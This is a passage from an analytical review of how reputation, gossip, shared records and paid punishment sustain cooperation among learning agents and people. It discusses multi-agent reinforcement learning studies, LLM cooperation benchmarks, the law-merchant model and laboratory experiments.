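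Here α sets how much weight the old opinion keeps. Agent i then replaces its opinion with the average among all agents within distance ρ, a group N that includes i but not j:

$$o_{ij}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\omega_{xj}$$

This is the DeGroot model, in which people reach agreement by repeatedly averaging their views. An agent keeps its own opinion when the radius ρ is 0, and everyone adopts the population average when the radius is unlimited.

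Suppose four agents stand in a line. Agent 1 has an opinion of −1 about an outsider, and the others, who have never seen the outsider, have an opinion of 0.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private opinions | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One round with adjacent neighbours | −1/2 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rounds with adjacent neighbours | −5/12 | −5/18 | −1/9 | 0 |
| One round with everyone | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

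Agent 1 averages its own −1 with agent 2's 0, while agent 2 averages three opinions. Agent 4's opinion does not change until the third round. If no agent moves or sees anything new, local averaging eventually brings all four to −1/5. If agent 2 had been the witness, they would have ended at −3/10, because an agent in the middle of the line has more neighbours and therefore more influence. Full broadcast gives −1/4 whichever agent was the witness.

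Averaging also treats an agent with no information as if it had a neutral opinion. An average of −1/4 can mean that one agent has a strongly negative opinion of the outsider and three have never met it, or that all four have mildly negative opinions. A sanction log would distinguish these cases.

Opinions affect an agent's reward through its reputation. Whenever somebody gives agent j a nonzero mark, the system averages the raw opinions of j across the whole population. Agent j's reputation E is the mean of the last K such averages. The learning algorithm then adds it to the reward r from the game:

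$$R_j=r_j+\beta E_j$$

Wu and Silva set β to 1 throughout. Since E lies between −1 and 1, reputation can add or subtract up to one unit at every step.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the simpler of the two games, fifteen agents play 1,000 rounds and are randomly assigned to three tables of five in each round. Each agent sees its own reputation and its opinions of its tablemates, then chooses one action to play against all four of them. Its payoff is the average of the four results, which come from the payoff table in the first section.

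A cooperator gets +1 from every tablemate. A defector gets −1 from each tablemate who cooperated and no mark from those who also defected, so agents condemn defection only when it exploits them.

Agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whether opinions travelled a distance of 5, 10 or to everyone. Agents without reputations consistently defected. Each figure is an average of ten runs. Cooperation took longest to reach its final level and varied most between runs when opinions were shared with the whole population, though the differences in speed were small.

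Wu and Silva suggest that the radius mattered little because agents quickly get to know one another first-hand. In each round, an agent has a 4/14 chance of sharing a table with any given other agent, so after ten rounds it has met about 97% of the population, and gossip can't add much. But they did not run this game with a radius of 0, so we can't tell whether agents needed gossip at all. The game also has no map, and they do not explain what a distance of 5 or 10 means in it.

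The reward suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the reputation bonus removes the dilemma at every radius. Once opinions have settled, an agent that always cooperates with cooperators earns 2 from the game and 1 from its reputation, for a total of 3. An agent that always exploits them earns 3 and loses 1, for a total of 2. Among steady defectors, a cooperator earns 0 + 1 = 1 and a defector earns 1 + 0 = 1, since mutual defection draws no mark. Cooperating is therefore better among cooperators and no worse among defectors, even if no agent ever treats defectors differently.

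### What wider sharing changed in Harvest

In the second game, Harvest, ten agents gather apples on a map. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and they stop growing in an area that agents have stripped bare. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for a while. Each agent sees up to five squares in every direction, and three rules determine the marks it gives:

- An agent that eats one of the last two apples in the observer's view gets −1, while one that stands next to such an apple and leaves it gets +1.
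- If the observer sees no apples at all, every agent in its view gets −1.
- An agent that fires at a target whose reputation is zero or higher gets −1. Firing at a target with a negative reputation draws no mark.

An agent sees another agent as yellow if its opinion of that agent is zero or higher, and as red if its opinion is negative.

The table compares the groups at the end of training, over ten runs each. Sustainability is the average step, out of 1,000, at which agents eat their apples; eating at a steady rate would give about 500. Equality is one minus the Gini index, so it equals 1 if everyone eats the same amount. Peacefulness is the average number of agents not in time-out. Punishment accuracy is the share of beam hits that struck agents with a negative reputation. Wu and Silva present most of these results as curves, so the table mostly gives rankings.

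| | No reputation | Private (ρ = 0) | Local (ρ = 5) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples per agent | About 50, after an early peak of 67 | Over 110 | Over 110, more than private | Highest |
| Sustainability | About 260, down from 480 | Above no reputation, but varies widely between runs | Higher than private and more consistent | Highest |
| Equality | About the same as private | About the same as no reputation | About the same as private | Lowest |
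| Peacefulness | Lowest | High | High | Slightly below private and local |
| Punishment accuracy | Lowest | Middle | About the same as private | Highest |

The biggest difference was between agents with reputations and agents without them. Those without reputations stripped the field of apples early, while all three groups with them ate more than twice as many. Sharing reputations more widely brought smaller gains in apples and a clearer gain in sustainability. Under population-wide sharing, returns rose more slowly at first and overtook those of the other two arrangements only after about 5,000 of the 10,000 training episodes.

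Wu and Silva say that punishment accuracy increases with the radius, but they also report that the private and local groups ended up at similar levels, so only population-wide sharing improved accuracy. Local sharing may not have helped because the local radius equals the viewing distance, so agents gossip mostly with others who can see much the same part of the map and learn little from them about agents elsewhere.

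Population-wide sharing made the group less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation becomes recognisable to everyone, which exposes it to repeated time-outs and makes that reputation hard to repair. The colours would strengthen this effect because they show only whether an opinion is negative, not how negative it is. In the four-agent example, only agent 1 sees the outsider as red when opinions are private. Two agents do after one round of local sharing, and all four do after a population-wide broadcast, even though averaging has weakened the shared opinion to −1/4.

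Reputations do not fade with time either. An agent gets a good mark only by leaving one of the last apples alone while another agent is watching. It cannot do that during a time-out, so it returns with the same reputation it had before.

Lower equality may be fair if the agents with the fewest apples are the ones that overharvest. But the second rule gives a bad mark to every agent standing in a bare field, including those that did nothing to strip it, so some of the punishment counted as accurate may be misdirected. Distinguishing fair punishment from misdirected punishment would require comparing each target's harvesting with the punishment it received.

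Wu and Silva conclude that local sharing offers the best balance, because it keeps most of the gain in sustainability without the loss of equality. That conclusion is reasonable for these groups, but they tested only one local radius, 5, on one map with ten agents. The same radius could work quite differently in a larger group.

### How private the private condition is

The algorithm calculates reputation by averaging opinions across the whole population at every radius. In the example, the outsider's new reputation entry is −1/4 even if agent 1 never tells anyone what it saw, so a private opinion directly affects the outsider's reward. The "private" agents therefore all learn under the influence of a public score, even though they don't share their opinions with one another.

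In Harvest, an agent that eats 110 apples in 1,000 steps averages 0.11 reward per step from them, while its reputation score can add or subtract up to 1 per step. Maintaining a reputation of 0.11 instead of 0 is therefore worth as much as all the apples it eats. With β at 1, these agents are mainly learning to maintain a good reputation, which helps explain why reputation made a large difference and the radius a much smaller one.

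The public score also affects how the agents judge one another. Whether an observer condemns a shot depends on the target's population-wide reputation, which an observer with only private information could not know. Suppose agent 1 has seen the outsider strip a field and rates it −1, while the other three agents rate it 0.5. The average is (−1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.125, so if agent 1 fires at the outsider, any witness lowers its opinion of agent 1.

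Punishment accuracy uses the same standard, so this shot would also count as a mistake, even though agent 1 may be the only one who knows what the outsider did. With population-wide sharing, agent 1 would see the outsider as yellow and probably not shoot. Part of the improvement in accuracy could therefore come only from agents agreeing more closely with the average opinion. Accuracy would also rise if more agents had negative reputations, because a random shot would be more likely to hit one.

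Sharing opinions still made a difference. The three groups had the same rules and the same kind of reward, so the differences in sustainability and equality presumably come from the radius. The experiment shows how widely agents should share opinions when they already have a strong incentive to keep a good reputation. In a more private version, Wu and Silva could reward each agent based on the opinions of those that can currently see it. They could also remove the bonus, as in COOPER, where reputations matter only if other agents act on them.

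The results are little help in deciding how widely to share a sanction log, because the agents in *Gossip Agents* know the rules from the start and need to find out only who has broken them. The classifiers in the ablation have to discover the rule, and they ignore names. An agent learning a rule can use any case, even one between distant strangers, whereas an agent checking reputations needs information only about those it will deal with. Wide sharing is therefore easier to justify for rules than for reputations, although no experiment has varied both in the same group.

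### Showing more of the past

Designers also have to decide how much of an agent's past others can see. *CoopEval* varied this with six language-model agents, running on models from 2024 and 2025, which met new partners in every round. In one version, an agent saw what its partner had done in the last three rounds and what the agents it played against had done. In the other, it also saw those agents' own histories, which can show whether a defection was a punishment or unprovoked.

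In theory, the longer history is more useful. *CoopEval* proves that a complete version of it can sustain cooperation even if agents can make only credible threats to punish, which they would have good reason to carry out. For the shorter history, the paper proves only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour but some threats may be empty.

On a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (universal cooperation), the models averaged 0.32 with the partner's own history but a lower 0.23 with the longer history. In a single round without any history, they scored 0.07. The table breaks down the averages by game on the same scale.

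| | Partner's own history | Earlier partners' histories as well |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods game | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.67 | 0.43 |

About two-thirds of the overall difference comes from the trust game, in which one player decides how much to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. The conclusion that extra context does harm therefore depends heavily on this one game. In the traveller's dilemma, where two sellers try to undercut each other, neither history helped much.

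*CoopEval* also tried showing two, three or four past rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. Average payoffs were 1.49, 1.41 and 1.42 with the partner's own history, and 1.54, 1.36 and 1.41 with the longer history, on a scale from 1 (universal defection) to 2 (universal cooperation). Two rounds gave the highest payoffs with both histories, but four did no worse than three. With two rounds, the longer history did slightly better, though the difference was within the variation between runs.

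The problem was probably how the models interpreted what they saw. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history yet. Agents that react this way will do better with less history to read. *CoopEval* suggests that the models have trouble with long histories or that the prompt describes them confusingly. More recent models might handle them better. The experiment gave every agent the same kind of access, so it tested how much history to show, not how many agents should see it.

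### A registry that answers questions

A group can keep the whole record in one place and let agents ask about their next partner, instead of sending the record to everyone. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) modelled such a system, inspired by medieval merchant courts, in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*. A judge, the "law merchant", settles disputes and lists traders who have not paid the damages they owe, but cannot force anyone to pay.

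The traders play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs and never meet the same partner twice. Honest trade is worth 1 to each. Cheating an honest partner yields 1 + g, and if both cheat, both get 0. When traders know nothing about a partner's past, cheating has no consequences, so everyone cheats. Full information about everyone would solve the problem but would be expensive to provide. With the registry, each trade goes as follows:

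1. Each trader can pay a fee Q to ask whether the partner has an unpaid judgment. Both traders learn who asked and what the answer was.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader that was honest and got cheated can appeal at a cost C, but only if it paid for a query beforehand.
4. The judge awards damages D, which the cheat can pay or refuse to pay.
5. If the cheat refuses, the judgment goes on its permanent record.

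Traders deal honestly only if both have asked and neither has an unpaid judgment. With γ again as the discount for each round of delay, and if the payment of damages wastes nothing, this arrangement is an equilibrium when

$$\frac{\gamma(1-Q)}{1-\gamma}\;\geq\;D\;\geq\;\max(g,\,C)$$

The left side is what a trader with a clean record can expect from all its future trades. Damages must not exceed this, or a cheat would rather lose its clean record than pay. Damages must also be at least as large as the gain from cheating, or cheating would be profitable, and at least as large as the cost of an appeal, or victims wouldn't complain.

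For example, let Q = 0.2, g = 1.5, C = 1 and γ = 0.8. Future trade is then worth 0.8 × 0.8/0.2 = 3.2, so any award between 1.5 and 3.2 will deter cheating and still persuade a cheat to pay. If the judge awards 2, a cheat that pays loses 0.5 overall, while one that refuses saves 2 but gives up 3.2 in future trade. The victim spends 1 to recover 2. If trade is less frequent and γ drops to 0.5, future trade is worth only 0.8, and no award can do both.

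When the system works, nobody cheats, so nobody appeals or pays damages. Each trader earns 1 − Q per round, or 0.8 in the example, and the queries are the only running cost. Milgrom and colleagues argue that asking around would usually cost more in a large community. A trader would have to find out who its partner had dealt with before and track those people down, and for the prisoner's dilemma it would need at least two rounds of history. They point out that any system based on boycotts involves paying for some kind of information, but they do not prove that the registry is the cheapest arrangement.

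A query to the registry returns only whether a trader has an unpaid debt, which is much less information than a sanction log or even a reputation score contains. A trader that cheated last year and paid its debt looks the same as one that never cheated, which avoids the problem of the agent in Harvest that can't repair its reputation. A newcomer also can't learn from the registry what counts as cheating. In the model, everyone already knows this, and the judge never makes a mistake.

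Milgrom and colleagues also consider a dishonest judge who threatens to report a false debt unless a trader pays a bribe. In their equilibrium, a trader that pays once can expect the same demand every time, so if it paid, its best plan would be to cheat its current partner and give up honest trade. With the numbers above, this would bring at most 2.5 − 0.2 = 2.3, even if the bribe was tiny. A trader that refuses loses one round of trade but keeps future trade worth 3.2. Traders therefore refuse, and the judge gets no bribe and loses a fee. Milgrom and colleagues expect it would be harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide real debts.

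Historians dispute how well the model fits the Champagne fairs, the trading centre that partly inspired it. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues note that merchants at the fairs did not have to make queries because officials controlled who could enter, so anyone they met inside was presumably in good standing. An entry check like this saves traders from having to read the record, but it requires someone with the power to keep people out.

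The model's main contribution, which does not depend on this history, is to show how a registry can make enforcement serve each trader's own interests. Asking about a partner, reporting a cheat and joining a boycott all help other traders, so each trader might prefer to leave them to somebody else. But under the registry, a trader that skips the query can't appeal, and its partner, knowing this, will cheat it. A victim that appeals gets more in damages than it spends. A trader loses nothing by boycotting a debtor, because the debtor would cheat it anyway. An agent that fires a beam at an offender has no such arrangement, and it loses time it could have used to gather apples.

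## What makes agents bear the cost of punishing

Designers can offset the reward that agents lose by punishing if they give extra reward for correct punishment, as the pseudoreward in the Classifier Norm Model does. They can also put each punishment on the punisher's own record, in the hope that other agents will treat the punisher better. A good reputation doesn't require anyone to supply extra reward, but it was not enough in the most direct test with learning agents.

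### Paying agents to punish

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies a berry-gathering game in which an agent that punishes correctly gains more points than it loses. An earlier manuscript, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), by the same group, describes the game in detail. Eight agents from a population of twelve play at a time, gathering berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, and berries grow back so fast that agents don't compete for them.

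Pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent starts to get only 1 point from every berry. It has usually eaten other colours in the meantime, so it can't easily tell which colour did the harm. Agents that had to find this out for themselves never learned to avoid pink.

In another version, eating pink berries is taboo. An agent that eats one changes colour in the other agents' view. It can't see this mark itself, so it can't immediately tell which berry is taboo. The punisher loses 20 points when it fires the beam, and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, the punisher receives those 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears.

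The mark is a public record with a single entry. It disappears once the offender has been punished, just as a debt is removed from the merchants' registry once it is paid. It identifies offenders but not punishers. An agent earns 15 for hitting a marked target and loses 20 for hitting an unmarked one. If a fraction q of its targets are marked, it earns 15q − 20(1 − q) = 35q − 20 per hit on average, so punishing is profitable only if q is above about 57%.

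Agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked targets. This happened fastest in groups without a taboo, where hitting anyone brought only a loss. In groups with a taboo, agents then got better at catching marked targets, and later ate fewer forbidden berries. This order makes sense because an agent can't learn that pink berries bring punishment until others punish fairly reliably. Punishment declined as offenders became scarce. Groups with the taboo also earned more in total than groups without it, even after subtracting the losses from punishing.

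### Practising on a harmless rule

Köster and colleagues then added a "silly rule", a taboo on a second berry that is harmless. Eating it leaves the same mark on an agent, and punishing that agent earns the same reward. Agents under both rules spent less time poisoned than agents under the important rule alone, even though the silly rule led them to give up good food and punish one another for eating it.

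The explanation is that a second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, whereas agents must learn to avoid each forbidden colour separately. If untrained agents ate all 24 colours equally often, one berry in 24 would produce a mark under one taboo and one in 12 under two, so punishers would have about twice as many targets to practise on. Once they are skilled, they quickly punish any agent that eats a pink berry, and that agent can link pink berries to punishment much more easily than to the delayed poison.

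Differences between the 15 populations trained under each set of rules fit this account. Under the important rule alone, populations that punished more early in training spent much less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. Under both rules, the correlation was −0.5 and narrowly missed statistical significance. These correlations are weak evidence by themselves, because a population that learned everything faster would show the same pattern. But the two conditions differed only in the extra rule, and when the researchers put single agents in an otherwise empty room with a marked agent or a pink berry, those trained under both rules had learned sooner to hit the marked agent and avoid the berry.

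The benefit to total reward was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a gain that remained significant after statistical correction only in the third and fourth. After that, the reward lost to maintaining a useless rule seems to have offset the gain from better health. *Silly Rules Improve the Capacity of Agents to Learn Stable Enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger benefit in bigger groups, and when more berry types or a longer delay made the poison harder to identify. A designer might therefore use a harmless rule as a training aid and withdraw it later, though these experiments did not test this.

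In this game, the environment defines what counts as an offence, marks every offender without error and rewards the punisher. The game provides good evidence that agents need practice at punishing, but it can't show whether they would punish for the sake of their reputation.

### Reputation without a profit

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023; published in a journal in 2025), five agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent has up to three deep Q-networks: one to choose a partner, one to play and one to decide whether to punish. Each run lasts 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and the researchers repeated every experiment 20 times.

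Every agent has a public reputation, which is always accurate and accumulates over its whole life. Cooperating adds 1 and defecting subtracts 1. Punishing a defector adds 2, and punishing a cooperator subtracts 3. In the versions with partner choice, each agent looks at all the reputations at the start of an episode and picks a partner. The chosen agent can't refuse, so popular agents play more often.

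An agent that punishes loses 10 points, and its target loses 3. Dasgupta and Musolesi tried two bonuses for punishing a defector. With a bonus of 7, the punisher still loses 3 points overall, so only the reputation could make punishing worthwhile. With a bonus of 12, it gains 2 points overall. Neither scheme gives a bonus for punishing a cooperator. The table compares a single punishment under these schemes with one in the berry game.

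| | Berry game | Bonus of 7 | Bonus of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher, if the target offended | +15 | −3 | +2 |
| Punisher, if it did not | −20 | −10 | −10 |
| Target | −35 | −3 | −3 |
| Whole group, if the target offended | −20 | −6 | −1 |
| Whole group, if it did not | −55 | −13 | −13 |
| Accuracy at which punishing becomes profitable | 57% | Never | 83% |

With the bonus of 7, no population learned to punish and all ended in defection, even those with public reputations and partner choice. With the bonus of 12, every population learned to punish and came to cooperate. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that reputation and partner choice are not enough to solve the second-order free-rider problem among learning agents.

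The agents used reputations to choose partners. With the larger bonus, they learned to choose cooperators nearly every time. They did not learn to favour punishers in general, but with direct punishment they learned to favour agents that punished defectors.

The scoring rule, however, makes a reputation for punishing hard to interpret. An agent that defects and then punishes a defecting partner gets −1 + 2 = +1 for the round, the same as an agent that cooperates and punishes no one. Two defectors that punish each other every round would therefore earn the same reputations as two cooperators. An agent choosing a partner sees only the total, so it has reason to be wary of points earned by punishing. Scoring punishment separately would be a fairer test of whether a record can motivate agents to punish.

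### Victims, bystanders or both

The runs with the bonus of 12 also compare who punishes. With direct punishment, the two players judge each other after every round. With third-party punishment, two randomly chosen outsiders each judge one of the players. The combined version uses both.

| | Direct | Third-party | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation at the end | High, but lowest of the three | Higher | Highest, and reached soonest |
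| Misdirected punishment | Widespread early, then almost none | Less common early, but persists | Less common early, but persists |
| Total reward at the end | Highest | Middle | Lowest |

With direct punishment, agents punished cooperators often enough to discourage cooperation for about the first 140 episodes. Defection stayed common, so agents had many chances to learn that punishing defectors benefited them. Correct punishment then spread, cooperation rose sharply around episode 350, and punishment soon fell to the lowest level of any version. About a tenth of the agents kept defecting, probably because so little punishment remained.

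Groups with third-party punishment began to cooperate much sooner. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became rare before all the agents had learned whom to punish, so some kept punishing cooperators. The silly rule in the berry game eased the same lack of practice at punishing, but no one has tried adding a harmless rule here.

These lasting mistakes explain why the most cooperative groups earned the least reward. Punishing a cooperator takes 13 points from the group, while punishing a defector takes only 1 because the 12-point bonus comes from outside the group. The combined version has twice as many occasions for such mistakes, and it earned the least throughout training. Ranking the three arrangements by cooperation would almost reverse their ranking by reward. The ranking by reward depends on who funds the bonus, though. If members funded it themselves, correct punishment would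 also take 13 points from the group.

Partner choice raised cooperation under direct punishment and smoothed out small cycles of alternating free riding and punishment, but it slightly slowed learning under third-party punishment. Populations of up to 30 agents behaved much like those of five.

### Reputations at the moment of punishing

When Dasgupta and Musolesi let punishers look up their targets' reputations, defection became dominant under both direct and third-party punishment. Reputations did help agents choose partners and, in groups with third-party punishment, decide whether to cooperate.

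Dasgupta and Musolesi infer that punishment works better when it responds to what an agent has just done than to its past behavior. The punisher's bonus depends only on the target's latest move, which the punisher can already see, so knowing the target's reputation doesn't help it earn the bonus. Reputation can also mislead, since an agent with an excellent record may have just defected. In *Gossip Agents*, by contrast, a bad reputation made an agent a legitimate target, and punishment became more accurate when the whole population shared opinions.

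The problem may also come from how the network receives reputations. An agent that cooperates in every round collects 20,000 reputation points over a run, while the network represents each move as 0 or 1. Unless the reputations are rescaled, they could easily outweigh the moves. In that case the experiment would show a fault in the encoding and provide little evidence about public records.

Dasgupta and Musolesi also varied what the reputation score was based on. A score based only on punishing produced the most cooperation for the first 500 episodes but much less by the end. Scores based on both playing and punishing did best, though scores based on playing alone did almost as well with third-party punishment. A record of who punishes may therefore be most useful early on, when hardly any agents have a history of cooperating.

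### When punishing saves the punisher money

In theory, reputation can sustain punishment. The best-known model is in Panchanathan and Boyd's *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004). Members of a group of n first decide whether to give up C to contribute to a joint project. They then play rounds of mutual aid. In each round, one random member needs help, and each of the others can give up c to provide it with a benefit b. Another round follows with probability w, and everyone knows everyone's history.

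"Shunners" contribute to the project and help only members in good standing. Anyone who fails to contribute is in bad standing for life. A member who contributed but then fails to help someone in good standing loses its own standing until it next helps. Intended help fails by accident with probability e. In a group of Shunners, a member that neither contributes nor helps does worse than the rest if

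$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{1-e}{1-w}\,(b-c)(1-we) > C$$

The left side is roughly what a member in good standing gains from all future mutual aid. With n = 100, w = 0.95, e = 0.05, b = 2 and c = 1, it equals 17.9, so Shunners can enforce contributions that lower the contributor's payoff by up to that much.

Shunners punish by refusing help, which saves them c. A member that contributes and then helps everybody, including those in bad standing, loses c each time a Shunner would have refused. Second-order free riding therefore lowers a member's payoff, as long as accidents keep putting a few members in bad standing. Reputation in this model only prevents others from mistaking a justified refusal for stinginess, and doesn't reward the punisher.

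Reputation had to provide a much larger incentive in Dasgupta and Musolesi's study, because their agents lost 3 points with every correct punishment. Their result does not contradict the theorem, but it suggests that refusing to cooperate may be easier to sustain than punishing with a beam, provided that the record includes enough context to show why an agent refused.

The theorem's condition does not include the project's benefit to the group, so Shunners can enforce a harmful custom just as well as a useful one. They also can't become established in a population that already practises mutual aid regardless of who contributed. A lone Shunner treats its neighbours as free riders and refuses to help them. They treat these refusals as offences and stop helping the Shunner. Panchanathan and Boyd acknowledge that the model does not explain how such a system originates.

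Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objects that the model omits agents that defect only in the mutual-aid stage, and finds in a simplified version that cooperation breaks down once they enter. Under the original rules, such an agent would lose its good standing the first time it refused a deserving member, so the objection seems to depend on how the simplified version treats refusals. *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* examines a more lenient rule, under which helping a member with a bad reputation also counts as good. This rule keeps cooperation stable but doesn't keep out second-order free riders.

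In *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) show that under a range of realistic conditions, concern for reputation in a smaller group undermines reputation in a larger one. For instance, an agent might care more about its reputation among other agents made by the same company than about a record that everyone shares.

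### Why people punish

People often punish others even when doing so cannot improve their own reputation. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) had 132 people play public goods games in anonymous groups of four that changed every round. A player could give up 1 point to take 3 from someone else. In some sessions, players learned after each round how much they had been punished. In others, they learned this only after ten rounds, so being punished could not change their behavior before then.

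Players punished at least as much when news of punishment was delayed. The share who punished in a given round was about 12 percentage points higher than in sessions with immediate news, and contributions were about 4 tokens higher out of a possible 20. Fudenberg and Pathak take the punishment result as support for the view that people enjoy punishing shirkers. The finding that delay raised contributions is less secure, because contributions already differed in the first round, before anyone had received any news, and only two sessions had immediate news.

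If people do enjoy punishing, the bonus of 12 and the pseudoreward give software agents a motive that people already have. People also start with expectations, which an agent that learns from scratch lacks. Players in the delayed sessions kept contributing, perhaps because they correctly guessed that others were punishing shirkers. But Sousa (2010) found in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement* that, even among people, the possibility of punishment did not promote cooperation when punishments seldom took effect.

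A public record of punishers can still help, as Kamei and Putterman show in *In Broad Daylight* (2015). They had 324 students play public goods games in fixed groups of four for 15 rounds. In the most open version, players saw who had punished whom in the current and earlier rounds, and each round had an extra stage in which anyone could punish anyone. They contributed an average of 18.3 out of 20 points, compared with 14.0 in a similar game with anonymous punishers and no extra stage.

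In a more private version, players learned only who had just punished them and could retaliate. They contributed 10.3, compared with 14.5 in the corresponding anonymous game, though this difference was only marginally significant. Identifying punishers only to the players they punished may therefore lead to lower contributions than keeping them anonymous.

Kamei and Putterman found that the open record changed how players retaliated. In the open version, players retaliated about 15 times as strongly, per point received, against someone who had punished an equal or higher contributor (unfair punishment) as against someone who had punished a lower one (fair punishment). Only 5.6% of fair punishments in the open version led to retaliation. In the private version, players retaliated less strongly against unfair punishers than against fair ones. Kamei and Putterman found little sign that the open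 record worked by shaming those who left the punishing to others, since players rarely punished anyone for failing to punish.

The record therefore seems to have made it safer to punish free riders and riskier to punish cooperators. Kamei and Putterman suspect that players learned which punishments the group considered legitimate by seeing the whole pattern. Their design can't isolate the record's contribution, because the open and private versions also differed in whether players kept the same labels and whom they could punish. Neither open history nor the extra stage alone brought a statistically significant gain over the anonymous game.

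Reputation can also replace punishment. Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, gave 265 people the option to punish, to gossip by sending notes about group members to those members' next partners, both or neither. Over four rounds, the option to gossip raised average earnings from 56 to 64 points, while the option to punish lowered them from 65 to 55. Gossip also raised contributions slightly, by about one point per round, but punishment had no clear overall effect on them.

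People who could both gossip and punish punished less than those who could only punish. Gossip was free in this experiment, and four rounds may be too few for the benefits of punishment to appear. But if telling others about a cheat is easier than confronting it, a reputation system may give agents less reason to punish.

### Why learners fail where theory predicts success

Theorems such as Panchanathan and Boyd's describe populations in which everyone already responds to reputations. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents start without any preference for partners that punish. Until they develop one, a correct punishment under the smaller bonus is just a loss of 3 points, and once agents stop punishing, the others have no punishers from which to learn the preference. The Q-learners that ignored the central observer's labels got stuck in a similar way, and a similar remedy might work here. If a fifth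 of the population were fixed agents that always chose known punishers as partners, punishing might begin to gain agents more points than it loses them.

Their agents also have trouble connecting a punishment with its reward. Q-learning credits an action with later benefits through the value of the next situation, but the punishing network's only input is the two players' latest moves. A better reputation does not change that input, so the network has almost no way to learn that punishing led to better partners. Adding the agent's own reputation to the input might fix this. Dasgupta and Musolesi report that showing reputations did harm, but only in experiments where some versions reached cooperation, presumably with the larger bonus.

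Even a network that could detect the connection would discount the benefit heavily. Agents choose partners once every ten rounds, and the discount factor is 0.9. A benefit that arrives ten decisions later counts for only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of its value, so it must be worth 8.6 points to offset a loss of 3. Two extra points of reputation are unlikely to produce a benefit that large once scores reach the hundreds or thousands.

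People in laboratory experiments avoid most of these problems. They know what a reputation is before they start, and they may find punishing satisfying in itself. The record in *In Broad Daylight* also worked mainly by redirecting retaliation. These learners can't retaliate, because the input to their punishing network shows how an agent played but not whom it punished.

Selfishness can't fully explain the failure to punish either. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang et al., May 2026) includes a comparison method that trains a separate punishing network to maximise the whole group's reward. This network had no reason to free ride on other punishers, yet it failed to learn useful punishment in any of the paper's four main games. A fine brings a benefit only after its target changes its behaviour. That can take many episodes, and by then it is hard to tell which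 fine was responsible.

### Taking the decision away from the agent

Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by not requiring agents to learn when to punish. Each agent first trains a network to predict what another agent would do if its goal were to hurt the first one as much as possible. A high predicted probability therefore marks an action as harmful, and any action with an above-average probability counts as defection. If four possible actions have predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the average is 0.25, so the first two count as defection. The first draws the full fine, and the second draws 0.3/0.5 = 60% of it.

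A second formula determines how often to punish. The agent divides the past into windows and checks whether the other agent defected less after being fined. If punishment failed in three of four earlier windows, the probability of punishing falls to 1 − 3/4 = 25%. An agent that never reforms gets fewer and fewer fines, which limits the punisher's losses. The procedure uses no reputations or shared log, and it doesn't pay agents for punishing.

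The method did better than every alternative in a set of small games about collecting coins, clearing snow, hunting and foraging. Replacing its harm-predicting network with a random one cut total reward from 24.6 to almost zero in the coin game and from 439 to 61 in the foraging game. When all agents used the method, always punishing instead of adjusting the probability of punishment changed the results by less than 0.2%, because the agents soon stopped defecting. The adjustment mattered only against fixed opponents that ignored fines. The reward totals leave out the fines and the cost of imposing them, though both should be small once defection is rare.

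Methods that reward agents for punishing did poorly in some of these games. In the two-player coin game, a method labelled CNM ended with both agents punishing every action and collecting no coins. Tang and colleagues attribute the method to Yaman and colleagues, but the label and the use of pseudorewards fit the Classifier Norm Model better. This is a harsh test, because two agents hardly make a group with a norm, but it shows that agents can learn to punish just for the bonus when nothing outside them checks whether the punishment was deserved. The environment provided that check in the berry game and the prisoner's dilemma.

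Tang and colleagues call it clearly unrealistic to assume that punishing directly benefits the punisher. But they also make a strong assumption, that every agent runs the procedure whether or not it gains by doing so. In their five-agent public goods game, each agent fines a free rider 0.7. If one agent switched the procedure off, the other three could still fine a free rider a total of 2.1, which is more than the 0.4 it saves by not contributing. The agent that opted out would then be a successful second-order free rider, because it could rely on the others to punish.

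## False reports and how a record can weigh its sources

A group can spare its members most of the burden of punishing offenders by having them report to a central body that punishes instead. Reporting takes little effort, so agents have less reason to leave it to others, but so does false reporting. The simulations with sanction logs avoid this problem because the environment writes the log. Vinitsky and colleagues compute it from the true state of the world and the agents' actual actions, so a recorded zap always happened, even if the target did nothing to deserve it. In their hypothetical example of cars, however, the cars would write to the shared database themselves, so a company could upload honks that never happened or leave out some that did.

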